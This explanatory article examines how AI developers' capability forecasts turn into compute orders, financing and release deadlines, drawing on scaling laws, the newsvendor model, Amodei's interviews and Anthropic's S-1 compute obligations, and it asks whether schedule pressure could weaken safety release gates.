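# When capability forecasts turn into investment targets at AI developers

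## Forecasts, targets and commitments at an AI developer

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, and sells access to them. The data centres that train and run these models take a year or more to build, so a developer's managers have to order capacity for models that do not exist yet. They base these orders on predictions of what the models will be able to do and how much customers will pay for them. They use the same predictions to hire staff and tell investors what revenue to expect. Once a company has spent money on a prediction, its managers have a reason to make it come true on schedule, which could cause problems when safety tests show that more time is needed.

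### One number, three uses

A *forecast* is a statement of what someone expects to happen, with or without a probability. A *target* is a result that an organisation has decided to achieve and that others will judge it by. A *commitment* is an obligation to pay, build or deliver that is costly to undo. Writers on planning have long complained that businesses confuse these. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online forecasting textbook, calls forecasts, goals and plans "three different things". In *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, McConnell writes that executives who ask for an estimate often want a promise, or a plan for hitting a date they already have in mind.

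Mountain Goat Software's *Separate Estimating from Committing* gives an everyday example. A team of programmers estimates that a job will take seven months. Their manager passes the number to a vice president, who passes it to the client, and somewhere along the way the estimate becomes a commitment.

Suppose seven months was the team's median estimate, so the project was equally likely to finish earlier or later, and it finishes in month nine. If the number is only a forecast, it was off by two months, and the team learns something from the error. If the vice president has adopted it as a target, the team has failed and somebody has to answer for it. If the client has signed a contract based on it, the delay costs money. The chance of running late was the same in all three cases, but nobody told the client about it.

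Loose vocabulary makes it easier for forecasts to turn into targets. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) reviewed software engineering textbooks and research papers and found that writers often use the term "effort estimate" without defining it. They believe this contributes to the industry's cost overruns, which is plausible, though a review of terminology can't establish it.

AI developers produce both forecasts and targets, and the two can sound alike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a forecast in early 2025 when he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). A *capability milestone*, a stated level of AI ability tied to a date, is usually closer to a target. For example, OpenAI planned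 to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*).

### What compute is for, and why developers order it early

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electric power that developers use to train and run AI models, or the processing that this equipment provides. Developers use some of it for the final training run that produces a model for release, and much more for the trial runs, tests of new methods and generation of artificial training data that come before it. They use the rest to serve customers, because answering each question a user types into a chatbot takes processing.

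Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Serving customers also cost OpenAI less than research and training that year, on the press reports that Epoch AI collected. The pattern seems to have lasted. Anthropic spent far more on computing for future models than on serving current ones in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. (An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.)

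A developer can move computing capacity between research and serving customers, which matters for interpreting its motives. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a developer first decides how much compute to have in total, and customer demand then determines how it is divided. If demand is lower than expected, the spare capacity goes to research and the company loses money, while if demand is higher, the company profits but has less capacity left for research.

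Amodei put the lead time for building or reserving a data centre at a year or two. Independent figures are similar, though some sites take longer. GlobeSt (2026) reported that the sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI assumes by default that fitting out a building, installing the racks and connecting the network takes another 150 days after the roof is on.

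Getting power to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most US markets and a national average wait of four years for power. This seems hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The fast builders probably start with sites where someone else has already waited for a grid connection and permits, since such sites are worth much more than undeveloped land. Developers order some capacity even further ahead. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

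The owner of a new data centre wants to know that someone will pay for it. A *take-or-pay contract* provides that assurance by requiring the buyer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Advance commitments of various kinds dominate parts of this market. CoreWeave (2026), a company that rents out AI computing, drew 98% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from customers who had committed beforehand. Companies that build for themselves, as Google does, also risk paying for capacity they don't use, because they can't return a data centre. Their cost is *capital expenditure*, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips.

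### From predicted capability to release date

In simplified form, a forecast travels like this:

predicted capability → predicted demand → compute order → financing → revenue promise → release date

Real companies combine or reorder some of these steps, and a company with large profits from other businesses can skip the outside financing. But each arrow stands for an inference or a deal that can fail.

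Developers predict capability largely by extrapolating from scaling laws, the observed regularity that models improve with more training compute and data. The trend may bend, or it may hold but deliver a year late. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that being off by one year could bankrupt a company that had bought enough compute to match the full forecast. Some companies depend on these predictions more than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as a bet on one expected capability, AI that improves AI, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals.

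Demand has to be forecast separately from capability, because a model can do something impressive that customers won't pay much for. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings of less than 10% from AI. This shows that the value many firms get from AI lags behind what it can do. It doesn't show that customers are leaving, and Anthropic's revenue grew steeply in the same half-year.

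The developer then orders computing capacity, usually without being able to write the forecast's uncertainty into the contract. Amodei could attach 70 or 80 percent to a prediction, but a lease commits the buyer to a fixed amount, so a cautious buyer can only order less than the forecast implies. The data centre may also open late. Phillips-Robins estimates in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. Delays and cancellations look common. SynMax, a firm that sells data on construction progress, counted announcements of over 30 gigawatts of US capacity for 2026 and now expects around 10.

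Lenders then finance the order. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal. Anthropic promised to lease chips for five years, and a company that exists only for this transaction borrowed from investors against that promise. The company buys the chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments go towards the debt. Broadcom, a supplier that benefits when more of these chips are used, agreed to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders can refuse such a deal or charge more for it. Here they charged more for the portion that Broadcom didn't back, although that portion was also last in line for repayment, which would have raised the rate anyway. Once the deal closes, other companies owe money because of the forecast, and the developer can no longer revise it quietly.

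Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its payment commitments, Kahn reports. Those commitments run for years, but many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so the income from them can stop within weeks.

Developers often report progress towards such promises as *annualised revenue*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, then adds twelve times its monthly subscription income. For a growing company, the result is much higher than the revenue earned over the past year. If sales start at $10 million in January and rise by $10 million every month, the company has earned $780 million by the end of December, but its annualised revenue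 based on December's sales is $1.44 billion. An investor who lends against the larger number is assuming that monthly sales will hold at December's level.

The last step is the release of a new model. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Amodei said that a developer that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its demand, so a revenue promise is partly a promise to release new models at certain times. There is some evidence that this affects schedules. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI could have put more training compute into GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025, and likely chose not to take the time because of market pressure. Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, and its inference does not cover how long OpenAI tested the model for safety.

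### Release gates

A *release gate* is a rule that bars a developer from training a model further or releasing it until stated safety tests or safeguards are in place. Developers set out their gates, and who decides on them, in a written policy called a *safety framework*. In early 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's framework sorted models into levels, which he compared to the biosafety levels for handling pathogens. A model would reach level three if it could talk an unskilled person through work on biological, chemical or radiological weapons that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. Anthropic would then have to add protections against misuse and theft of the model.

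If a developer releases a model only when its test results are good enough, nobody knows the release date in advance. Suppose the tests last six weeks and have a one-in-four chance of finding a problem that needs two more months of work. If the developer has promised customers the model six weeks after training ends, finding such a problem would force it to break the promise, lower the standard for release, ship a restricted version, or ship to fewer customers. Adding two spare months to the schedule would remove most of the conflict, but when the tests went well, a finished, expensive model would earn nothing for those two months.

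The tests are also not always conclusive. Amodei told the same audience that testers cannot be sure what a model can do before a great many people use it. Someone therefore has to judge whether the testing was sufficient, and a deadline can influence that judgement without anyone breaking a written rule.

Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises prospective shareholders to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases. Amodei says that Anthropic has accepted such a delay before, holding back its first Claude model for about six months over safety concerns, at a real commercial cost. But the company had no product on the market then, so the delay is weak evidence about what happens when lenders and suppliers are waiting for payment.

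### Three claims and a rival explanation

The concern about forecasts and investment comes down to three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Capability forecasts make themselves come true, because developers and investors believe them and pay for the compute and staff that bring the capability about. This is a *self-fulfilling forecast*.
2. Forecasts that have become commitments create *schedule pressure*, the push to finish by a fixed date when the work or the checks would take longer.
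3. That pressure weakens release gates, so that developers ship models they would otherwise have held back or tested further.

A self-fulfilling forecast isn't a fault in itself. The OTexts chapter defines planning as finding the actions that make forecasts match goals, so a company that predicts a better model and then builds it has planned well. The claim that a forecast fulfilled itself becomes interesting when the capability would have come much later, or not at all, if people hadn't believed the forecast. Schedule pressure may lead staff to drop features or work weekends without cutting safety tests.

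A rival explanation, which has decent support, is that developers buy compute because customers already want more than the developers can serve, and that capability forecasts have little to do with it. Epoch AI describes Anthropic as securing more compute in response to rapidly growing demand, and Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that surges in the use of Anthropic's coding product strained the company's capacity. When Amodei explained to the Dwarkesh Podcast how he decides on data centres, he started from Anthropic's revenue curve.

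Present demand can't fully explain the compute purchases, though, because before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, investors had already assembled much of the financing that Epoch AI traced. That financing was a bet on the future, either that revenue would keep growing or that models would reach some level of ability by some date. The difference matters for safety. If purchases follow revenue, a missed capability milestone is an embarrassment, and release gates face the ordinary commercial pressure that any popular product creates. If purchases follow predicted capability, a late model leaves a shortfall in the developer's plan for paying its bills. How a developer uses its compute won't show whether revenue or predicted capability drove the purchases, because it decides how to split the compute between research and customers after buying it.

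Some kinds of evidence answer these questions better than others. Planning theory explains how a forecast can become a promise, but does not show that this has happened at any AI developer. Company filings set out a company's obligations but are a poor guide to why it accepted them, because lawyers draft the risk warnings to limit liability. Executives do give reasons when they present earnings, though they want to reassure their audience. Published roadmaps give a date and a level of ability, and measurements of progress can then show whether the developer met them, but neither can show what would have happened without the forecast. Studies of other organisations can sometimes isolate the effect of a deadline, although those organisations may not resemble an AI company. The record of release decisions is the most direct evidence on the claim about weakened gates, but outsiders usually see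 the release date and the published test results and seldom the argument that preceded them. A written safety policy shows what a developer has promised to do, which is useful mainly when a deadline has tested that promise.

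## How much computing to buy before demand is known

Researchers have a decent formula for predicting part of how good a future model will be, but a developer has only a few years of sales figures for predicting how much customers will pay to use it.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, over and over. The *training loss* measures how badly it does this: the loss is low if the model gave a high probability to whatever came next. A *scaling law* relates the loss to the resources that a developer puts into training. The simplest version is a power law:

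L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants. The formula is useful for planning because researchers can estimate the constants from small, cheap training runs and extrapolate to larger runs before anyone pays for them.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Amodei and colleagues, 2020) puts α, the exponent relating loss to compute, at about 0.05, provided that developers split the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more training. With that exponent, adding compute dependably reduces the loss, but large reductions are very expensive. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

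Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a more detailed law, in which loss depends separately on model size and the amount of training text, and can't fall below a fixed floor. They found that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. Their own model beat one four times its size that had used about the same compute. This makes it slightly harder to decide how much compute to order, because the loss a developer can achieve with a given amount also depends on the training recipe, which may change before the data centre opens.

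Customers pay for a model that can fix a bug or read a contract correctly, and a developer can't infer those abilities directly from the model's loss. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, but found some other abilities hard to predict.

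*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. A model's score on such a test depends on how much probability it gives to the specific wrong answers offered, and this doesn't change smoothly as the loss falls. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) had more success by comparing the test scores of about 100 public models. A few underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences, and within a family of models, those abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

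Newer models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and a grader rewards good answers. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that this stage had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees the same regularity there, with scores on many kinds of task rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. He was a little less sure about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a basic scientific discovery. He still gave a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, meaning large numbers of AI systems that each match a Nobel Prize winner.

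None of this research is about revenue. Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025. That is very few data points, and nobody has a theory of why sales should grow tenfold a year. *Anthropic CEO weighs in on AI bubble talk and risk-taking among competitors* reports that Amodei said he would be "really dumb" to assume the pattern would continue.

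### The newsvendor model

Operations research, the mathematical study of planning problems, has a standard model for buying before demand is known. In it, a newsvendor buys papers in the morning and can't buy more later or return the leftovers. Each paper she could have sold but didn't buy costs her cᵤ in lost profit (u for under), and each paper left unsold costs her cₒ (o for over).

Suppose she has a stack of Q papers and wonders whether to add one more. The extra paper earns her cᵤ if demand turns out to be greater than Q, and otherwise it loses her cₒ. Write F(Q) for the probability that demand is Q or less. The extra paper is worth buying as long as

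(1 − F(Q)) × cᵤ > F(Q) × cₒ

and she should stop when the two sides are equal, which rearranges to

F(Q) = cᵤ / (cᵤ + cₒ)

If a missed sale costs a newspaper seller as much as an unsold paper, the ratio is one half and she should order enough papers to meet the median daily demand. If an unsold paper costs three times as much as a missed sale, the ratio is a quarter and she should order few enough papers to sell out on three days in four.

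Suppose an AI developer thinks it will need $50 billion, $100 billion or $250 billion of compute, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Because demand can take only these values, the developer should order the smallest amount at which F reaches the ratio. F is 0.3 at $50 billion, 0.7 at $100 billion and 1 at $250 billion. A bolder forecast of what its models will be able to do then changes the probabilities to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6.

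| Cost of an unused unit, if a missing unit costs 1 | Ratio | Order on the original forecast | Order on the bolder forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the two errors cost the same) | 0.5 | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| 3 (weak demand could ruin the firm) | 0.25 | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.2 (the firm can reuse spare capacity) | 0.83 | $250 billion | $250 billion |

Developers that share the original forecast could still order anywhere from $50 billion to $250 billion of computing. Outsiders therefore can't infer a company's beliefs about AI from the size of its orders unless they also know how much ordering too much or too little would cost it.

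The bolder forecast raises expected demand by 40%, from $130 billion to $182.5 billion. The order in the top row rises by 150%, and the cautious firm's order doubles. These increases are so large partly because the example has only three scenarios. With a continuous range of scenarios, the orders would change gradually.

The cautious firm's order rises from $50 billion to $100 billion once the probability of the worst scenario drops below 25%. The order should stay the same even if the managers came to believe that the best case was worth $2,500 billion instead of $250 billion. An optimistic capability forecast should affect a firm like this only if it lowers the estimated probability of the worst scenario.

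The model accounts poorly for the risk of ruin because it assigns the same cost to every unused unit. A developer can survive a poor year after overbuying a little, but overbuying by a lot would put it out of business. Setting cₒ to 3 is a crude way to allow for that. An alternative is to require that the company survive in all but the worst few cases, which is close to how Amodei describes Anthropic's purchasing.

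### Amodei's "cone of uncertainty"

At the New York Times DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025, Amodei described a "real dilemma" because data centres take years to set up and it is uncertain how fast AI's economic value will grow, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports. He called the range of possible outcomes the "cone of uncertainty". According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, Amodei didn't know whether Anthropic's revenue a year later would be $20 billion or $50 billion, but the company already had to decide how much compute to have in 2027. If it bought too little, it would lose customers to competitors, and if it bought too much, it could go bankrupt.

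Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's rule was to buy an amount of computing that the company could pay for even in the "10th percentile" scenario, where only a tenth of possible outcomes are worse. He suggested that some rivals were "YOLOing", or betting everything on optimistic assumptions, but wouldn't name them when pressed (The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*).

In the newsvendor model, a firm that orders only the 10th percentile of demand treats an unused unit as nine times as costly as a missing one. Amodei's rule is less strict because it requires only that Anthropic be able to pay for the compute, even if it doesn't use all of it, and a profitable company can afford some idle equipment. This is why he said the size of his buffer depends on his margins.

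He gave Patel made-up figures to show the effect. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. Leaving out other costs, its profit is $50 billion, so its revenue could fall by a third before it lost money. If the same customers paid only $110 billion, a fall of a tenth would cause a loss.

In the same interview, Amodei described the risk of buying compute on the assumption that Anthropic's revenue would grow tenfold each year. The company started 2026 with about $10 billion in annualised revenue, so tenfold growth would bring it to $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Ordering compute to match would mean paying $1 trillion a year for five years. But if growth was only fivefold, or came a year late, he said Anthropic would go bankrupt. He didn't give revenue figures for those cases, but his assumptions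 imply $250 billion at the end of 2027 with fivefold growth and $100 billion with a one-year delay.

The faster a business expects to grow, the further its revenue falls short of the plan if that growth comes late. If growth comes a year late, a business that planned to grow 20% a year has about 17% less revenue than planned, while one that planned to grow tenfold in a year has 90% less.

Amodei's claim that even $800 billion of revenue would be fatal assumes a rather extreme order, which commits every dollar of forecast revenue to compute. The one-year delay is a better test. If growth stalls for a year and then resumes at the tenfold rate, annualised revenue would climb from $100 billion to $1 trillion during 2028. Sales for the year would total about $390 billion, against a compute bill of $1 trillion. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, which would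 cover about a fifth of the gap.

With an order half that size, the gap in 2028 would be about $110 billion, which the same cash could just about cover if the company had no other costs. So a trillion-dollar order would be ruinous, but the danger falls quickly as the order gets smaller. Even with enough cash to cover the gap, the company might not survive, because in January 2028 it would owe money at five times the rate it was earning it, and its lenders couldn't know whether growth was delayed or had ended.

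### When revenue comes later than the capability

Amodei is more confident about the technology than about the sales. He told Patel he had a hunch that the country of geniuses would exist within a year or two. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five, though he doubted it would take that long.

Part of the delay comes from the work a large company must do before it can use a new tool. A single programmer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, almost at once, but a large company has to get legal approval, arrange security permissions and rewrite old software that the tool has to work with. Amodei said that large companies adopt such products many months later than start-ups, though still much faster than they usually adopt new technology.

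Other delays are physical. If an AI system discovered a cure, people would still have to test the drug, manufacture it and get it to patients. Amodei pointed out that the covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio still survives in remote places after 50 years of vaccination.

A developer could therefore forecast AI capabilities correctly and still go bankrupt. Suppose the capability arrives in 2027, as forecast, and the developer has leased compute for five years from the end of that year. If revenue follows a year later, the developer has four years of good sales before the lease ends. If revenue takes five years, it arrives as the lease ends. In Amodei's own slow scenario, which is milder, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars by then, and it reaches trillions by 2030.

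Patel suspects that talk of slow adoption is "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the job. He argued that AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read a company's files in minutes and a firm can copy a model it has already vetted. Firms hire people all the time despite the trouble. If he is right, some of the lag comes from missing capability, and waiting for customers to adapt won't fix it. Large early orders would then be even riskier, because the capability forecast behind them would also be wrong. Patel nevertheless pressed Amodei to explain why he wasn't buying more computing.

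### The case for buying more

Patel argued that if Amodei believed his own forecast, he should want the biggest data centre he could get. Patel put human wages at about $50 trillion a year and said he would happily spend $5 trillion on compute to run an actual country of geniuses. He added that the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI if banks and drug companies were slow to hire them.

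In newsvendor terms, Patel thinks cₒ is small because a developer can always find something valuable for spare compute to do. Amodei answered that the returns diminish, and asked whether a developer would gain much by buying $1 trillion of compute a year instead of $300 billion. In his made-up example, raising the research share of a $100 billion compute budget from 50% to 70% costs $20 billion and gives researchers 1.4 times as much compute. With the exponent from the 2020 paper, using 1.4 times the compute in a single training run would cut the loss by less than 2%. This check is crude because a small drop in loss can bring a noticeable gain in ability, and most research compute goes to experiments anyway. But it suggests that spare capacity is worth much less than capacity that customers are paying for.

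Patel replied that the extra compute would matter if a competitor was buying a trillion dollars' worth. Amodei thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Patel's argument works best if the geniuses have already arrived. Amodei worries about the case where they arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. For that year, the developer would have a huge amount of equipment running ordinary models, and it couldn't pay the rent with research results.

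Patel concluded that Amodei's plans would suit somebody who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei denied this, saying he found it hard to see how that revenue wouldn't arrive before 2030. The worked example partly supports him, because the cautious firm orders $50 billion even though it sees a 70% chance of needing at least twice as much. A modest order is therefore compatible with a bold forecast. But it does mean the managers take the bad outcome seriously, which people who hear only the forecast might not realise.

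Amodei also noted that the industry as a whole was on course for the kind of spending Patel had in mind. He guessed that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that the amount was roughly tripling each year, which would mean around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that would cost at least $3 trillion a year.

A more recent argument for buying early is that compute is scarce and other buyers will take it. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) introduces a discussion with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, in which both speakers expected those two companies to outbid everyone else because they earn more from each unit of compute. A developer that buys too little then loses more than a few sales, because customers who leave may not come back and a rival may already have the capacity. This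 raises cᵤ and therefore the best order size.

The developer may also not bear the whole cost of overbuying. According to Epoch AI, Google, like Broadcom, has promised to absorb part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop. Shareholders can't lose more than they put in, so once an order is large enough to bankrupt the company, making it larger costs them nothing more. An owner who cared only about money might therefore order more than the table suggests. Founders who want the company to survive would give the risk more weight. The largest technology companies can pay for a bad guess out of other profits. Amazon alone planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026).

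### What Anthropic planned for, and what happened

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough compute for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for the full tenfold growth. He also guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year. Instead, revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would multiply it about 80 times in a year. By May, Anthropic was short of compute, and Fortune (2026) reported that the shortage had pushed it into a partnership with a rival, Elon Musk.

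Amodei's later accounts of the plan are hard to reconcile with his February account. "We tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year," he said at a company conference in May, VentureBeat reported. At the same event he said that Anthropic had planned for anything from a little growth to tenfold growth (CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*). In June he told Bloomberg that Anthropic had been planning for tenfold growth in compute itself (transcript in CEOInterviews' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

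The most likely explanation is that tenfold growth was the top of the range Anthropic considered, and that it bought compute for less growth than that. Its spending fits this explanation better than it fits the June remark. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's compute has grown faster than its spending because chips also provide more computing per dollar over time, but probably not by enough to turn fourfold annual growth into tenfold.

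The shortage was also smaller than "80x against 10x" makes it sound. Tenfold growth over a year is about 1.8-fold growth per quarter. Revenue slightly more than tripled in the first quarter, so demand at the end of March was about 1.7 times what a tenfold plan would have allowed for. Amodei argued in the June interview that planning for 80-fold growth would have been irrational, because if growth had then been only tenfold, the company would have had an eighth of the revenue it had planned on.

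He added that a company with real demand can usually find more compute within a month or two. If so, the newsvendor can buy more papers at noon, which makes running short less costly and a small early order more sensible. Anthropic's deals with Musk's SpaceX, which Forlini puts at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, show that a developer can buy late on a very large scale. But SpaceX might not have had capacity to rent if every developer's sales had tripled at once. A developer that bought too much could also struggle to sell the excess, because a disappointment about AI would probably reduce demand from all the buyers together.

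Growth then slowed sharply. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, equivalent to growing about 4.4-fold a year. He links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Scaling laws don't help predict that kind of demand, because a developer's models can improve on schedule while a competitor's improve faster.

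Kahn puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.28 billion. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for the year will come to almost $50 billion. That is the top of the range Amodei gave in December 2025, when he was planning for the lower side. One good year doesn't make that plan a mistake, since it was meant to protect the company if demand was weak. But because of that caution, Anthropic's customers ran into strained servers and usage limits in the spring.

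By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Sina's *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺* (2026) reports Amodei saying that the sum looked less enormous beside the company's cash and annual revenue, and that Anthropic still tended to estimate its needs conservatively. The obligations are spread over many years, whereas the trillion-dollar order that he had called fatal was for a trillion dollars every year. About half of them fall before the end of 2030, averaging a little over $100 billion a year. That is roughly the annualised revenue that Anthropic would have at the end of 2027 if its tenfold growth came a year late.

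## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's financial papers show

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have to disclose what they owe, so anyone can now look up how much computing Anthropic has ordered. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the securities regulator on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from investor presentations, an internal memo and leaks to the press, and are harder to determine exactly.

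### What the $900.9 billion counts

The $900.9 billion figure comes from the amendment of 10 November, and EconoTimes reports the timetable. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including that $70.7 billion, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

Two weeks earlier, press accounts had given totals from $475 billion to $800 billion for what appeared to be the same thing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the original filing had left the grand total blank, so readers added up whichever parts they thought belonged together.

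| Total | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy from its main suppliers |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The cloud purchases plus leases of chips |
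| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments as a whole, with no breakdown |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic on 2 November, in Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic on 10 November, in EconoTimes | Purchase and lease obligations, eight days later |

Leases account for the biggest difference. Accountants treat a contract to lease chips in someone else's building differently from a contract to buy cloud services, but both oblige Anthropic to pay for computing. The leases total $275 billion by Kahn's figures. New deals probably account for some of the remaining difference, because Anthropic kept signing them. Rijo reports that Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the first amendment. That $6.8 billion increase is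 more than Anthropic's whole compute bill for the second quarter, which was $5.6 billion.

Forlini writes that Anthropic signed for the $417 billion on 31 December 2025, but that date looks wrong for at least part of the sum. The SpaceX contracts, worth up to $120.5 billion, began in May 2026, and without them the cloud purchases in Kahn's count come to only about $355 billion. The leases for Anthropic's dedicated sites started around the end of September. If Forlini's date were right, a large share of the orders would predate the early 2026 jump in revenue, which would be important evidence about what drove them.

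### Which obligations Anthropic could still escape

Some of this money may never fall due. In the first amendment, when the total was $895.4 billion, Anthropic wrote that about $213.8 billion of it came from arrangements that a party could terminate, or that would start only if conditions were met, such as the supplier finding financing, premises or regulatory approval. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter post, lists several of these arrangements. Nscale, a data centre company, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money. Anthropic's deal with Lambda, another data centre company, shrinks by $34.9 billion if Lambda fails to get the lease on its building.

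At the time, Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, of which only $4.3 billion was conditional or terminable. That made 94% of the first year's payments firm, compared with about 75% for the later years.

The conditions also protect Anthropic's cash better than its plans, because if a supplier can't borrow, Anthropic doesn't have to pay but doesn't get the computing either. Anthropic added a warning to its risk factors that contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more, shrink or never come if its suppliers couldn't get financing. A week earlier, Elon Musk had claimed that lenders were already turning away companies that depend on AI data centres. His claim isn't neutral, because he runs SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic and would gain if those companies failed.

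The SpaceX contracts are easier to leave than their size suggests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. A second agreement brings the payments to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Both agreements begin with an initial period, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could leave one by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

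Anthropic apparently didn't class its SpaceX contracts as conditional, since two months of payments under them would exceed the $4.3 billion it put in that class for the whole year. If the grand total includes these contracts in full, about a third of it is conditional or avoidable. SpaceX can also end the contracts, and it could do so before the replacement capacity is ready.

Anthropic is also trying to commit in stages. Under a scheme it calls Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips that go inside. It secures the data centre space early but puts off ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain." Securing the space early makes sense because a grid connection can take too long to leave until later. Forlini puts the rent on these sites at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

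### How much revenue the obligations require

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. At the end of June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, meaning sales under signed contracts that it had yet to deliver. That is about two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn reports that roughly 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let the customer cut back or leave at short notice. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which makes revenue more dependable but reduces revenue per unit sold.

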